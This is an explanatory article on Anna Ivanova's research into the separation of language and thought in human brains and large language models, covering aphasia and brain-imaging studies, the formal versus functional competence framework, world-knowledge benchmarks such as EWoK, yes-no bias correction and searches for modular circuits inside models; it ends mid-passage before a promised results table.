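# Anna Ivanova on what large language models do and do not understand

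## The distinction between mastering a language and thinking

Anna (Anya) Ivanova is a cognitive neuroscientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies how language relates to thought in people and in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In articles, interviews and talks since 2022, Ivanova has argued that mastering language and thinking are separate abilities. If so, there is no single answer to whether an LLM "understands", and researchers have to ask about each ability separately. The argument rests mainly on studies of the human brain, several of them Ivanova's own.

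Ivanova grew up in Moscow and came to the United States at 17 to study science, according to *How neuroscience, machine learning and AI are shaping our future*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Evolving Leader. Georgia Tech's profile page, *Anna Ivanova*, lists a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT, 2017 to 2022), postdoctoral work there (2022 to 2023) and a current post as assistant professor of psychology. Ivanova's laboratory at Georgia Tech combines brain imaging, behavioural tests and experiments on LLMs. *MIT Technology Review* named Ivanova one of its 35 innovators under 35 in 2024, according to Georgia Tech's announcement, *Anna Ivanova Among Top Innovators in 'MIT Technology Review'* (2024).

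In the 2023 interview, Ivanova used the phrase "The sky is" to explain how an LLM is trained. An untrained model guesses the next word at random, for instance "key". The training procedure compares this guess with the actual next word, "blue", and adjusts the model slightly so that its next guess is closer. Repeating this over a vast amount of internet text teaches the model the patterns of the language. This stage rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users.

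### The evidence from the brain

In a 2024 interview on the podcast Multiverses, *Thinking Beyond Language*, Ivanova distinguished two senses of "thought". The broad sense is cognition, which includes reasoning, remembering and making sense of other people. The narrow sense is spontaneous inner thinking, as when someone lies in bed planning the next day. Nearly all the evidence concerns the broad sense, because an experimenter can give a volunteer a maths problem and record which brain areas respond, while spontaneous thinking is much harder to study. But the belief that people think in words usually comes from the narrow sense, and people differ widely in how much inner speech they report. Ivanova has a "pet theory", so far untested, that many philosophers are strong verbal thinkers who assume that everyone else is too.

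The central finding is that the brain has a language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. To find it, researchers put a volunteer in a functional MRI scanner, which measures brain activity, and show them sentences and then lists of pronounceable nonsense words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. Its exact position varies from person to person, so researchers locate it in each volunteer before testing how it responds to other tasks. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results. The network responds when people listen to speech, read, speak or follow sign language, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic, reason logically, listen to music, interpret gestures or work out what someone else is thinking.

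Demanding problems engage a different set of brain areas, the multiple demand network. Gao, Cheung and colleagues, with Ivanova as last author, compared this network with the language network in 52 people across six versions of a reading task (*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 2026). In some versions people only had to press a button, and in others they answered a question about the content. The language network responded strongly to sentences in every version, and somewhat more when the task required attention to meaning. The multiple demand network responded to sentences and nonsense alike when people had a task to do. The team could tell what a person was reading more easily from the fine pattern of activity in the language network, and what the person had to do with it more easily from the pattern in the multiple demand network.

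A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. To find that out, researchers study people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or comprehend language, most often after a stroke. Ivanova told Multiverses that these people can still solve maths problems and put pictures in order to make a story, that they laugh at a picture of a scuba diver biting a shark, and that some play chess at the weekend.

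Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, tested this with two men, S.A. and P.R. The men looked at line drawings of two characters interacting and judged whether each interaction was plausible. The drawings came in pairs, such as a policeman arresting a criminal and a criminal arresting a policeman, so the men had to work out who was doing what to whom as well as recognise the characters. S.A. got 91% right and P.R. 85%, against an average of 96% for healthy people of similar age. Using the same drawings, they then judged whether a simple sentence matched the picture. S.A. scored 61% and P.R. 46%, against 98% for healthy participants, and guessing would give 50%.

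That is a large gap, though it comes from two people, and P.R.'s score on the first task was still well below the healthy average. In the same study, 21 healthy adults judged the drawings in a scanner, and their language networks responded, but less than they did to sentences. One explanation is that people silently put the pictures into words. A later study, *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, makes that less likely, since it found a response even when people watched with no task that would give them a reason to describe what they saw. The network's preference for language is therefore one of degree. The aphasia results support the narrower claim that a person can make sense of a pictured event without a working language network.

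Computer code is a harder case for Ivanova's position. Code has a grammar, its symbols refer to things, and programmers write it partly for other people to read, so one might expect the language network to handle it. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 adults reading Python, a programming language full of English words, and 19 reading ScratchJr, a children's language made of pictures and arrows. Participants had to predict what each program would do. The team also wrote each problem in ordinary sentences that called for the same mental steps, which let them separate reading code from, say, doing the sum it describes.

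For both Python and ScratchJr, the multiple demand network responded more strongly to code than to the matching sentences. The language network responded more strongly to the sentences. It responded weakly to Python, and its response to ScratchJr was not reliably stronger than its response to nonsense words. The English words in Python do not seem to explain the difference, since replacing half of the variable names with Japanese ones had no effect, even for people who knew no Japanese. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, found much the same in fifteen experienced programmers. They also found that the areas for code overlap with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics. Both studies tested people who could already program.

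### Formal and functional competence

Ivanova and the linguist Kyle Mahowald applied this division to LLMs in the paper they led, which had four other authors. They posted a preprint in January 2023 and published the final version in March 2024. Ivanova told the McGovern Institute for *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning* (2024) that ChatGPT appeared while they were finishing the preprint, and that they spent the following year updating the argument for the newer models.

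The paper separates two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal linguistic competence means getting a language's words, grammar and statistical patterns right. A speaker with formal competence says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things, which also takes reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding. The grammar of "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" is easy, but to say it at the right moment, a speaker has to know something about drinking laws and apply it to the person addressed.

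Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs had largely mastered formal competence, at least in English, but that their functional competence remained patchy and often depended on extra training. Some of their stronger evidence for formal competence comes from a model trained on about as much language as a child might hear. On a benchmark of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not, the model picked the grammatical one 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people.

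Some researchers dispute even the claim that large language models have mastered language. In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, a reply to the preprint, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) point out that ChatGPT sometimes caught agreement errors and sometimes missed them, and defended its mistakes with explanations that no human speaker would offer. The exchanges they print are single conversations with the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. Asking a chatbot to justify a grammatical judgment also tests more than grammar, since most fluent speakers would struggle to do it well. The inconsistency is a fairer complaint, because people who have learned an agreement rule mostly apply it consistently.

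Having separated the two competences, Mahowald and colleagues name two fallacies. The first, "good at language, so good at thought", is the assumption that a system that writes long, coherent passages must have the knowledge and reasoning of a person who could write them. They trace its appeal to everyday life, in which fluent sentences have always come from thinking people, and note that users attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. The second, "bad at thought, so bad at language", is to take an LLM's failures of common sense as proof that it is a poor model of language. In the 2023 interview with The Evolving Leader, Ivanova warned against the first fallacy, saying that a model that gains one skill does not necessarily gain others at once. She added that such models might well become smarter, but not through fluency alone.

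The second fallacy is the contrapositive of the first, as the paper notes, so one clear case of good language with poor thought refutes both. Aphasia shows the opposite pattern, in which thought survives the loss of language. The human evidence that bears directly on LLMs comes from semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that the paper mentions only briefly. People with this disease can still speak, but they lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and they fail even when the test uses pictures. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, also argue for a double dissociation, in which either ability can fail while the other survives. Evelina Fedorenko was Ivanova's doctoral adviser and co-wrote most of the studies described here, so these works are not independent of one another.

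### What becomes of "understanding"

The words "understanding" and "meaning" ordinarily cover both competences, so Mahowald and colleagues split semantics in two. They count the meanings of words, and the way these combine into the meaning of a sentence, as formal competence, partly because the language network responds to both. They count general conceptual knowledge as functional competence because people can use it without words, as S.A. and P.R. did with the drawings. On this account, an LLM could understand a sentence in the sense that it registers what the words mean and how they fit together, but still lack the knowledge or reasoning to grasp what the sentence implies.

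The paper illustrates the distinction with the sentence "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", which uses a special English construction. The models under study could tell a correct instance of the construction from a faulty one, but had trouble drawing inferences from it. Given that sentence and the further information that the syntax is better, a reader concludes at once that the semantics is better, while the models struggled to do so. The example concerns models from before the paper's publication in 2024 and does not show what later ones can do.

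The test also does not cleanly separate formal from functional competence. Part of the construction's meaning is that the two halves of the sentence rise together, and by the paper's own rule, the meaning of a sentence belongs to formal competence. A model that misses the conclusion may therefore have failed to reason, or it may never have had the full meaning of the sentence. Leivada and colleagues had complained in a footnote that the line between formal and functional competence becomes blurrier once semantics is involved.

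Ivanova has since conceded something similar. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, calls the boundary "somewhat elusive, especially with respect to meaning" and distinguishes shallow from deep understanding instead. The language network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that it builds a meaning without checking it against the world. Ivanova and her co-authors write that this network "only knows how people talk about" things. They hypothesize that deep understanding requires the brain to pass the result on to other systems, which build a model of the people, objects and places described. They say there is strong evidence of this for very few systems so far. The clearest case is the network for thinking about other people's minds, which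 responds even when people only read a story about someone's beliefs.

### Whether thought develops apart from language

All of this evidence comes from adults. Leivada and colleagues object that language and thought could use separate brain mechanisms in adults without having developed separately in childhood. The objection has force for S.A. and P.R., whose brain damage came in their mid-forties and mid-fifties, after decades of talking and reading. Their scores show what a mind can do after losing language, but not what it would have been like if it had never had language.

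Leivada and colleagues go further, arguing that language may regulate many kinds of thinking that the usual tests for people with aphasia don't measure, and that turning a concept into a word may change the concept. They also cite evidence that a word's frequency can reflect how people perceive reality, and hold that this alone makes a robust separation between language and thinking untenable. That conclusion seems too quick, because the evidence shows that language carries information about the world, which Ivanova and co-authors accept, but not that the same brain areas process both.

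The 2024 paper acknowledges that language can contribute to cognitive development. Babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a label for them. Children who gain access to a language late are also late to reason about other people's minds. Even among adults, knowing specific number words predicts whether a person can represent exact quantities. In the 2020 study of code, Ivanova and colleagues also allowed that the language network might help people learn to program even if skilled programmers no longer need it. The philosopher Guy Dove made a similar point to The New York Times (2024) when he objected to the work of Fedorenko and colleagues. He said that people do not need language to have thoughts, "but it can be an enhancement".

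The concession matters more for LLMs than for adults with aphasia, because a model, like a child, has to acquire its abilities. If language helps children to form categories and reason about other minds, a large body of text might do some of the same for a neural network. Mahowald and colleagues accept that, in principle, a model trained only on language could acquire much of functional competence.

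## What models know about the world, and how Ivanova tests it

Much of functional competence depends on knowledge of the world, which researchers often discuss as "world models". Mahowald and colleagues divide this into world knowledge and situation tracking. World knowledge covers facts, such as who first walked on the moon, and common sense, such as what a lemon tastes like. Situation tracking means following the people and things in a story or conversation as events change them. Someone reading a detective novel needs world knowledge to see that arsenic is dangerous, and situation tracking to remember who poured the wine.

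The brain's language network does not appear to follow a text beyond a single clause. Another set of areas, the default network, probably connects events over longer stretches, and it also responds to stories told without words.

Mahowald and colleagues listed four weaknesses in the world knowledge of LLMs in early 2024. The models stated falsehoods, could answer the same question differently when it was reworded, and had trouble with common sense, which people rarely write down. Their facts were also hard to update. A person who hears an election result revises their beliefs after one sentence, but a developer has to find the right parameters in the model and change them without disturbing unrelated facts.

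The evidence on situation tracking was mixed. Some studies suggested that LLMs could track changes in a scene, but the models also produced text such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but the second refers to a dog after the first has said that Arthur doesn't own one.

False-belief tests require situation tracking and knowledge of how people think. In a typical story, one character moves an object while another is away, and the model must say where the object is and where the absent character thinks it is. In 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that LLMs might have acquired this ability spontaneously. Tomer Ullman soon replied with small alterations to the stories. In one kind of control, someone tells the absent character about the move, so that character no longer has a false belief. Mahowald and colleagues note that the models scored below chance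 with such controls in place. Guessing would produce chance scores, so the models were probably still giving the answer to the familiar story.

But failures on such stories are hard to interpret too. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues point out in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) that a model may fail a story about a transparent box either because it can't reason about beliefs or because it doesn't know what follows from the box being transparent. Ivanova's own tests therefore use much simpler material.

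### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether LLMs know which everyday events are plausible. Ivanova was joint lead author, and the journal version followed in 2023. The main set of sentences came in pairs that differed only in who did what to whom. In 128 pairs, a person acted on a thing, so swapping the two usually made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 pairs, both were living beings, and swapping them only made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

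The team did not ask the models any questions. They calculated how probable each sentence was according to the model, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Two of the five models, BERT and RoBERTa, predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so the team used a variant of this formula for them. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. Because both sentences contain the same words, a model could not succeed just by favouring common words. For comparison, people rated how plausible each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the team counted a pair as right if the plausible sentence had the higher average rating.

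The models scored between 93% and 98% on the impossible events, and people scored 100%. On the unlikely events, the models scored between 74% and 84%, and people scored 95%. The best model was MPT, a 2023 model with 30 billion parameters. The perfect human score on impossible events is partly due to the method, because the team dropped participants who did not rate the plausible versions of these sentences clearly higher than the impossible ones. The team did not screen people on the unlikely events, where the gap between models and people is larger.

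Two further sets of sentences gave results in between. The models averaged 89% and people scored 99% on 395 pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models averaged 85% and people scored 100% on 38 pairs from the 2021 study of S.A. and P.R., again with the roles reversed.

Accuracy on pairs also somewhat overstates what the models know. When Kauf and colleagues compared scores across the whole set, a sentence and its implausible reversal tended to get similar probabilities, because the scores depended more on the words than on the event described. The models' scores were also less consistent than human ratings when the team replaced words with synonyms. Human ratings of pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" correlated at 0.90, while the best models reached only 0.56. Changing a sentence from active to passive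 affected the models' scores much less, with correlations of 0.79 or more.

### Does reporting bias explain the gap?

Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may be responsible. People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what everybody knows. Unlikely events are therefore more common in text than in life, and a model trained on that text may assign them about the same probability as likely ones. Impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, almost never appear in text, so the model still assigns them a low probability.

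This fits the overall pattern, but the team did not test it and offered it only as "one explanation". To test it, they would have had to count how often each kind of event appeared in the training text and check whether the counts predicted the models' errors.

The paper offers two other explanations. One is that a verb like "buy" requires a living subject, and a model can learn this from word patterns alone. Success on the impossible events would then come more from knowledge of English than from knowledge of the world. In support of this, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal representations to separate possible from impossible events was less accurate on unlikely events. The other is that when both participants are living beings, a model may lose track of which one is acting.

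Confusion over roles can't explain the errors on the sentences about the actor, because the actor performs the action in both versions. Reporting bias doesn't obviously explain them either, unless actors who win battles get an unusual amount of coverage. The errors may instead occur because "won the battle" is a common phrase. Some errors in the main set are also hard to explain by reporting bias. For example, only one of the five models preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to its reversal, though a trainee teaching a craftsman is not especially newsworthy.

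Larger models also scored steadily higher on the unlikely events. They presumably learn from text with much the same bias as smaller models do, so the bias does not seem to set a fixed limit on what models can learn. Other research provides good evidence that reporting bias exists and affects what models learn about visible properties, such as the colour of bananas. It remains a reasonable guess that this bias also explains the gap between impossible and unlikely events.

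### Testing one concept at a time

A model may also prefer "The fox chased the rabbit" to the reverse simply because it has read the first sentence more often. The EWoK benchmark was designed to remove this shortcut. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target fits only one of the contexts. One item works like this:

- In one context, the piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left. The matching target is "The piano is right of Ali."
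- In the other, the piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns right. The matching target is "The piano is left of Ali."

The model gets half a point for each target to which it assigns a higher probability after the matching context than after the other one. A general preference for "left" or "right" doesn't raise the score, because each target appears with both contexts. A tendency to repeat words lowers the score, because "left" in the context goes with "right" in the target. A baseline that measured only word similarity between context and target scored 39% over the whole benchmark, below the 50% expected from guessing.

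Ivanova and colleagues wrote templates for concepts in 11 domains and filled them with different names, objects and places, producing 4,374 items in five versions. They ran 20 openly available models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and recruited 1,262 people to rate how much sense the combinations made. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%, and people scored 95%. The table below shows the results by domain, with the highest score by any model in the fourth column.

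| Domain | Example of what an item tests | Average model (%) | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being polite to someone is respecting them | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Social properties | Someone dependable is trustworthy | 83.9 | 90.5 | 99.7 |
| Material dynamics | Fabric folds and liquid pours | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Social relations | The person who pays the salary is the boss | 76.1 | 85.6 | 99.2 |
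| Quantitative properties | Someone who needs more does not have enough | 72.5 | 82.3 | 98.6 |
| Physical dynamics | A ball with a rotating speck is rolling | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68.3 | 77.8 | 97.5 |
| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves toward the ground | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Material properties | An object one can see through is transparent | 66.9 | 75.5 | 92.1 |
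| Physical relations | The object that takes up more space is bigger | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, then B is right of A | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |

Social concepts were mostly easier for the models than physical and spatial ones, and the version published in 2025 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* ranks the top and bottom domains in the same order. The clearest case is spatial relations, which were easy for people but hardest of all for the models. Physical relations were harder for people too. Material dynamics is an exception, perhaps because words like "fabric" and "fold" often occur together in text. The domains also differ in the length and design of their items, but domain still made a difference after the team controlled for this.

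Human participants also made errors. If a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is still north, but participants often accepted that it was now south. The team therefore scored both people and models against the intended answers rather than the majority human answer.

The newest models in this comparison date from the first half of 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what models in late 2026 can do. Ivanova and colleagues also tested only open models, for reasons Ivanova has explained elsewhere.

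### Rules for testing a model

In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (2023), Ivanova drew up 14 rules for giving cognitive tests to AI systems. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the commentary in January 2025 as *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs* (Georgia Tech notice of the same name, 2025). Ivanova asks what researchers can infer from a test result, and leaves aside the philosophical question of whether a machine can have mental capacities.

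Several of the rules address how a model could get the right answer without having the ability being tested. Researchers should find out what the model may have learned about the test in training, avoid famous test items, consider what shortcuts the model could take, and add control conditions that would expose them. They should also check that success carries over to other tests and not assume that a model solves a task the way people do.

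Under other rules, researchers who compare models with people should actually test people on the same items, under similar conditions, and say which population they come from. Culture-specific features of a prompt, such as its dialect, can also change a model's answers. The remaining advice is to be wary of test items written by crowdworkers or machines and of answers graded by another LLM. Researchers should also report the exact set-up and avoid drawing hasty conclusions from a few striking successes or failures.

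Someone might cite a model's correct answer to a well-known question as evidence that it understands that large things do not fit into small ones. The question begins "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and asks what is too small. Replacing "small" with "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. Hector Levesque and colleagues included such pairs in the Winograd Schema Challenge, which they proposed in 2012 as a test of world knowledge. By 2020, LLMs were answering more than 90% of its questions correctly.

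The rule against famous items applies here. The original set has fewer than 300 items, all online, so the trophy question may have appeared many times in a model's training data. Changing "trophy" to "prize" would not help much, because the two words are so closely associated.

The rule about control conditions weakens the claim more. Yanai Elazar and colleagues cut the sentences down until nothing in them could settle the answer, for example by leaving only "because it's too large". A model that relied on the meaning of the full sentence should then have had no consistent preference. The models still scored above chance, so part of their success came from associations between words. The headline score therefore overstated their knowledge of size, though they may still have had some. If a model passed new items with proper controls, that would support a claim about that kind of sentence,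 and each different test it passed would strengthen the claim.

Some of these rules are impossible to follow with closed models, because their developers do not disclose the training data and may change the model without notice. Ivanova concludes that basic research on cognition should prioritize open models, but that tests of closed ones remain useful for studying performance and safety. Because the strongest models are often closed, researchers tend to run the most careful tests on weaker ones.

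EWoK itself departs from one of the rules. In the main comparison, people rated sentences on a scale, while the team read off the models' probabilities without asking them a question. When the team gave the models the same rating task as people, with two worked examples, most did worse. Some gave the same number to every item. Even Llama 3 70B, the strongest at this task, fell to 59% when the team stopped giving half credit for ties. The team says it relied on probabilities because following instructions is an extra demand that can hide what a smaller model knows.

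### When "yes" and "no" mislead

Even simple yes-or-no questions can fail to show what a model knows, because the model may favor one answer. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Om Bhatt, then a student at Georgia Tech, and Ivanova turned EWoK items into questions such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" They made a second set from COMPS, a benchmark about the properties of things, with questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The right answer was "yes" for half the questions in each set, so an unbiased model should answer "yes" about half the time. They defined bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions.

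They tested 16 open models from four families. Many leaned heavily towards one answer, but which answer depended on the family, the questions and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS, but three of them leaned towards "no" on EWoK. Models further trained to follow instructions were less biased on average.

People are biased towards answering "yes", either to please the questioner or because they hear "yes" more often. Bhatt and Ivanova take the models' lack of a consistent "yes" bias as a sign that the human habit is mainly social. That inference is less certain than the measurement, since LLMs are trained on text that is very different from the conversation a child hears.

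The researchers correct this bias by measuring how strongly a model favours "yes" or "no" on average over a balanced set of questions, and removing that average preference from its other answers. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) applied a version of this correction to 12 newer open models. One test asked simple questions about situations, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after she has travelled to the park. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, answered 59% correctly before the correction and about 88% after it. A reader who saw only the uncorrected score would have concluded that the model could barely follow such situations.

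On the EWoK questions, the same model's score rose from about 66% to 72.5%. The version trained to follow instructions improved only from 75% to 75.5%, so a preference for one answer was not the main reason for its remaining errors. These figures cannot be compared with the original EWoK scores, which came from a different task. The correction has to be worked out separately for each model and prompt. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused one from another model or prompt, it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases.

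Other researchers disagree about the direction of the bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", which is closer to what Bhatt and Ivanova found in 2025.

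Bias is harder to correct for in questions of opinion. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes earlier work in which models too often gave the same answer when asked whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. A single "yes" to such a question mixes the model's verdict with a preference for the word "yes" and for whichever option comes first. Bhatt and Ivanova could balance their questions because they knew the right answers. Moral questions usually have no agreed right answer, so researchers have to vary the wording and the order of the options separately to find out which of these determines the response.

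## How the assessment changed as models improved

Ivanova's published judgement of LLMs softened within about a year. In the abstract of their January 2023 preprint, Mahowald and colleagues wrote that LLMs "still fail at functional competence tasks". In the final version of March 2024, they wrote that LLMs' performance on such tasks "remains spotty" and often depends on extra training or added software. They also replaced a heading about the "failure" of LLMs with one about how "non-augmented" LLMs, which work without outside tools, fall short.

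The assessment changed partly because the models had improved. The preprint described LLMs as unable by design to follow long texts, because most could take in only 512 to 2,048 tokens at once. The final version acknowledged that developers kept raising this limit, but argued that attending to every word of a book is inefficient. The preprint also described LLMs as unable to interpret sarcasm or complete jokes, while the final version called these abilities limited.

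The preprint used "LLM" mainly for "pure" models such as the original GPT-3, which learn only by predicting words in text. It described ChatGPT, which developers had also trained on human feedback, as more than an LLM. Its harshest judgment therefore applied mainly to pure models, not to most of the chatbots people have used since.

In the 2023 interview with The Evolving Leader, Ivanova warned that intelligence would not "come for free" with fluency. She also said that, despite her initial scepticism, she had been "struck by how pervasive" ChatGPT had become. People who had never heard of language models before that winter were using it to outline documents and organise their thoughts. The models' usefulness surprised her, but she still warned that ChatGPT was poor at maths and confidently stated falsehoods. She recommended it for tasks where the user already knows what a correct answer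 should look like.

### Arithmetic as failed pattern matching

Arithmetic was one of the main examples of the gap between language and reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could add and subtract two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. GPT-4 did well with small numbers but not with large ones.

Ivanova's explanation, in the May 2024 interview with Multiverses, was that a model has probably memorised the answers to many small sums because they appear in its training text. It can't have memorised the product of two long numbers, so it would have to work through the multiplication step by step. Instead, it often gave an answer that was close but slightly wrong. People tend to make different mistakes, and Ivanova took the difference as a sign that the model was still trying to complete a pattern. The host, James Robinson, wondered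 whether models might "just crack that" with enough data.

Later in the conversation, Ivanova mentioned a second possible cause of the errors. LLMs read text in tokens, and a model might receive 1618 as "161" and "8", which makes it hard to line up the digits. She thought that fixing a few small problems like this might make a model much better. A technical fix might be enough if the errors come from badly divided numbers, but a model that relies on patterns where a procedure is needed has to learn a new way of working. Ivanova did not choose between the two explanations. On whether LLMs could reason symbolically, she said, "Maybe they are, but not necessarily in the default way they operate."

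In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. By late 2026, AI systems were proving mathematical results that people had sought for decades. The long multiplication errors of models from 2020 to 2024 are now weak evidence about the best current ones. Ivanova's remark about the "default way" has held up better, because reasoning models improved by working through intermediate steps before answering. The 2024 paper noted that prompting a model to write out its steps closed part of the gap, though not reliably.

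### The forecast that capable models would be modular

Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that future models would need modularity, a division of labour like the brain's, to use language well in real life. Ivanova had already given a TEDx talk in May 2023 titled *To build smarter chatbots, look to the brain*.

The paper describes two ways to make a model modular. In built-in modularity, designers join a language model to separate components, such as a calculator, a memory store or a planning program. In emergent modularity, developers train a single network and specialised parts form within it. Such parts had already emerged in other fields. For example, networks trained to recognise both faces and objects have developed a separate part for each.

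On Multiverses, Ivanova's example of built-in modularity was a maths word problem. Suppose someone asks how many bottles there are in 4,817 crates of 36. The language model translates the question into code, 4817 * 36, and passes it to an interpreter, which runs the code and returns 173,412. The language model then puts the answer into a sentence. It has to work out what the question means, which it does well, but it doesn't have to multiply.

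Ivanova compared this to the brain, where the language network processes a calculation described in words before the multiple demand network solves it. On this view, language is "an interface to thought". Some developers had already adopted the approach. For example, ChatGPT could run Python code at the time of the interview.

The paper states the forecast with varying confidence. It says in one passage that successful models "will need to be modular", but in another it calls the idea that they would "require or benefit from" separate mechanisms a speculation. Elsewhere it accepts that a system without such a division could in theory behave the same way, and recommends building in the division as perhaps the safest route.

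The weaker versions of the modularity claim are hard to refute, because a model that improves by using a calculator counts as having built-in modularity, and modules may have emerged inside a model that improves without one. Only examining the network itself can show whether they have.

### Looking for the division inside models

An early attempt came from the Swiss university EPFL. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person. They gave 18 LLMs sentences and lists of nonwords, and picked out the units that responded most differently to the two. Switching off these units harmed the models' language more than switching off the same number of other units.

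The team also tried the method on mathematics and on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. EPFL's notice *New preprint* (2025) announced that the models had units mirroring the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks.

A follow-up that shared two authors with the first study did not support the claim about the other two networks. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 LLMs and five models that also accept images. They looked for mathematics units by comparing responses to hard and easy sums, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing responses to ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. They then switched off the 1% of units that responded most strongly.

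Switching off the units that responded most did no more damage than switching off random units or those that responded least. On one mathematics benchmark, switching off the least responsive units did the most harm. Switching off the "mathematics" units also affected theory of mind tests more than switching off the "theory of mind" units did. Either these models had no separate units for mathematics and theory of mind, or the method could not find them.

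The method is open to doubt because some neurons in LLMs have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* A search for large differences in activity will tend to find these neurons, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever their function. The objection also applies to the original language result. Comparing the chosen units with random ones does not answer it, because a random sample would contain few of these outliers.

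Hanna and colleagues, who thank Ivanova and Mahowald for discussing the paper with them, tested the forecast with a different method. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as naming the capital of France. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do most of the work alone. To check a circuit, they ran the model on the original sentence but gave every connection outside the circuit the values it would have had for an altered sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

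F = (*m*_C − *m*_0) / (*m* − *m*_0)

Here *m* is the full model's score, *m*_0 is its score when every connection carries the altered values, and *m*_C is the score with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means the circuit fully accounts for the model's performance. The team used the smallest circuit they could find that reached 0.85.

They compared circuits in two ways, with different results. The first was overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal circuits and 0.11 between formal and functional ones. If models had a single language network, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones.

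Second, the team measured how well a circuit for one task could perform another. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 across the two groups. Even within a group, one task's circuit usually recovered only a small part of the performance on another. Still, when the team clustered the tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks fell together. The models therefore showed some functional separation, but nothing like the brain's single language network.

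The strongest evidence for emergent modularity is from August 2026. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item had two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer:

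importance = (activity on version 1 − activity on version 2) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To check that these neurons mattered, they replaced the neurons' activity with the values from the other version of the problem and measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks. The table gives Han and colleagues' results.

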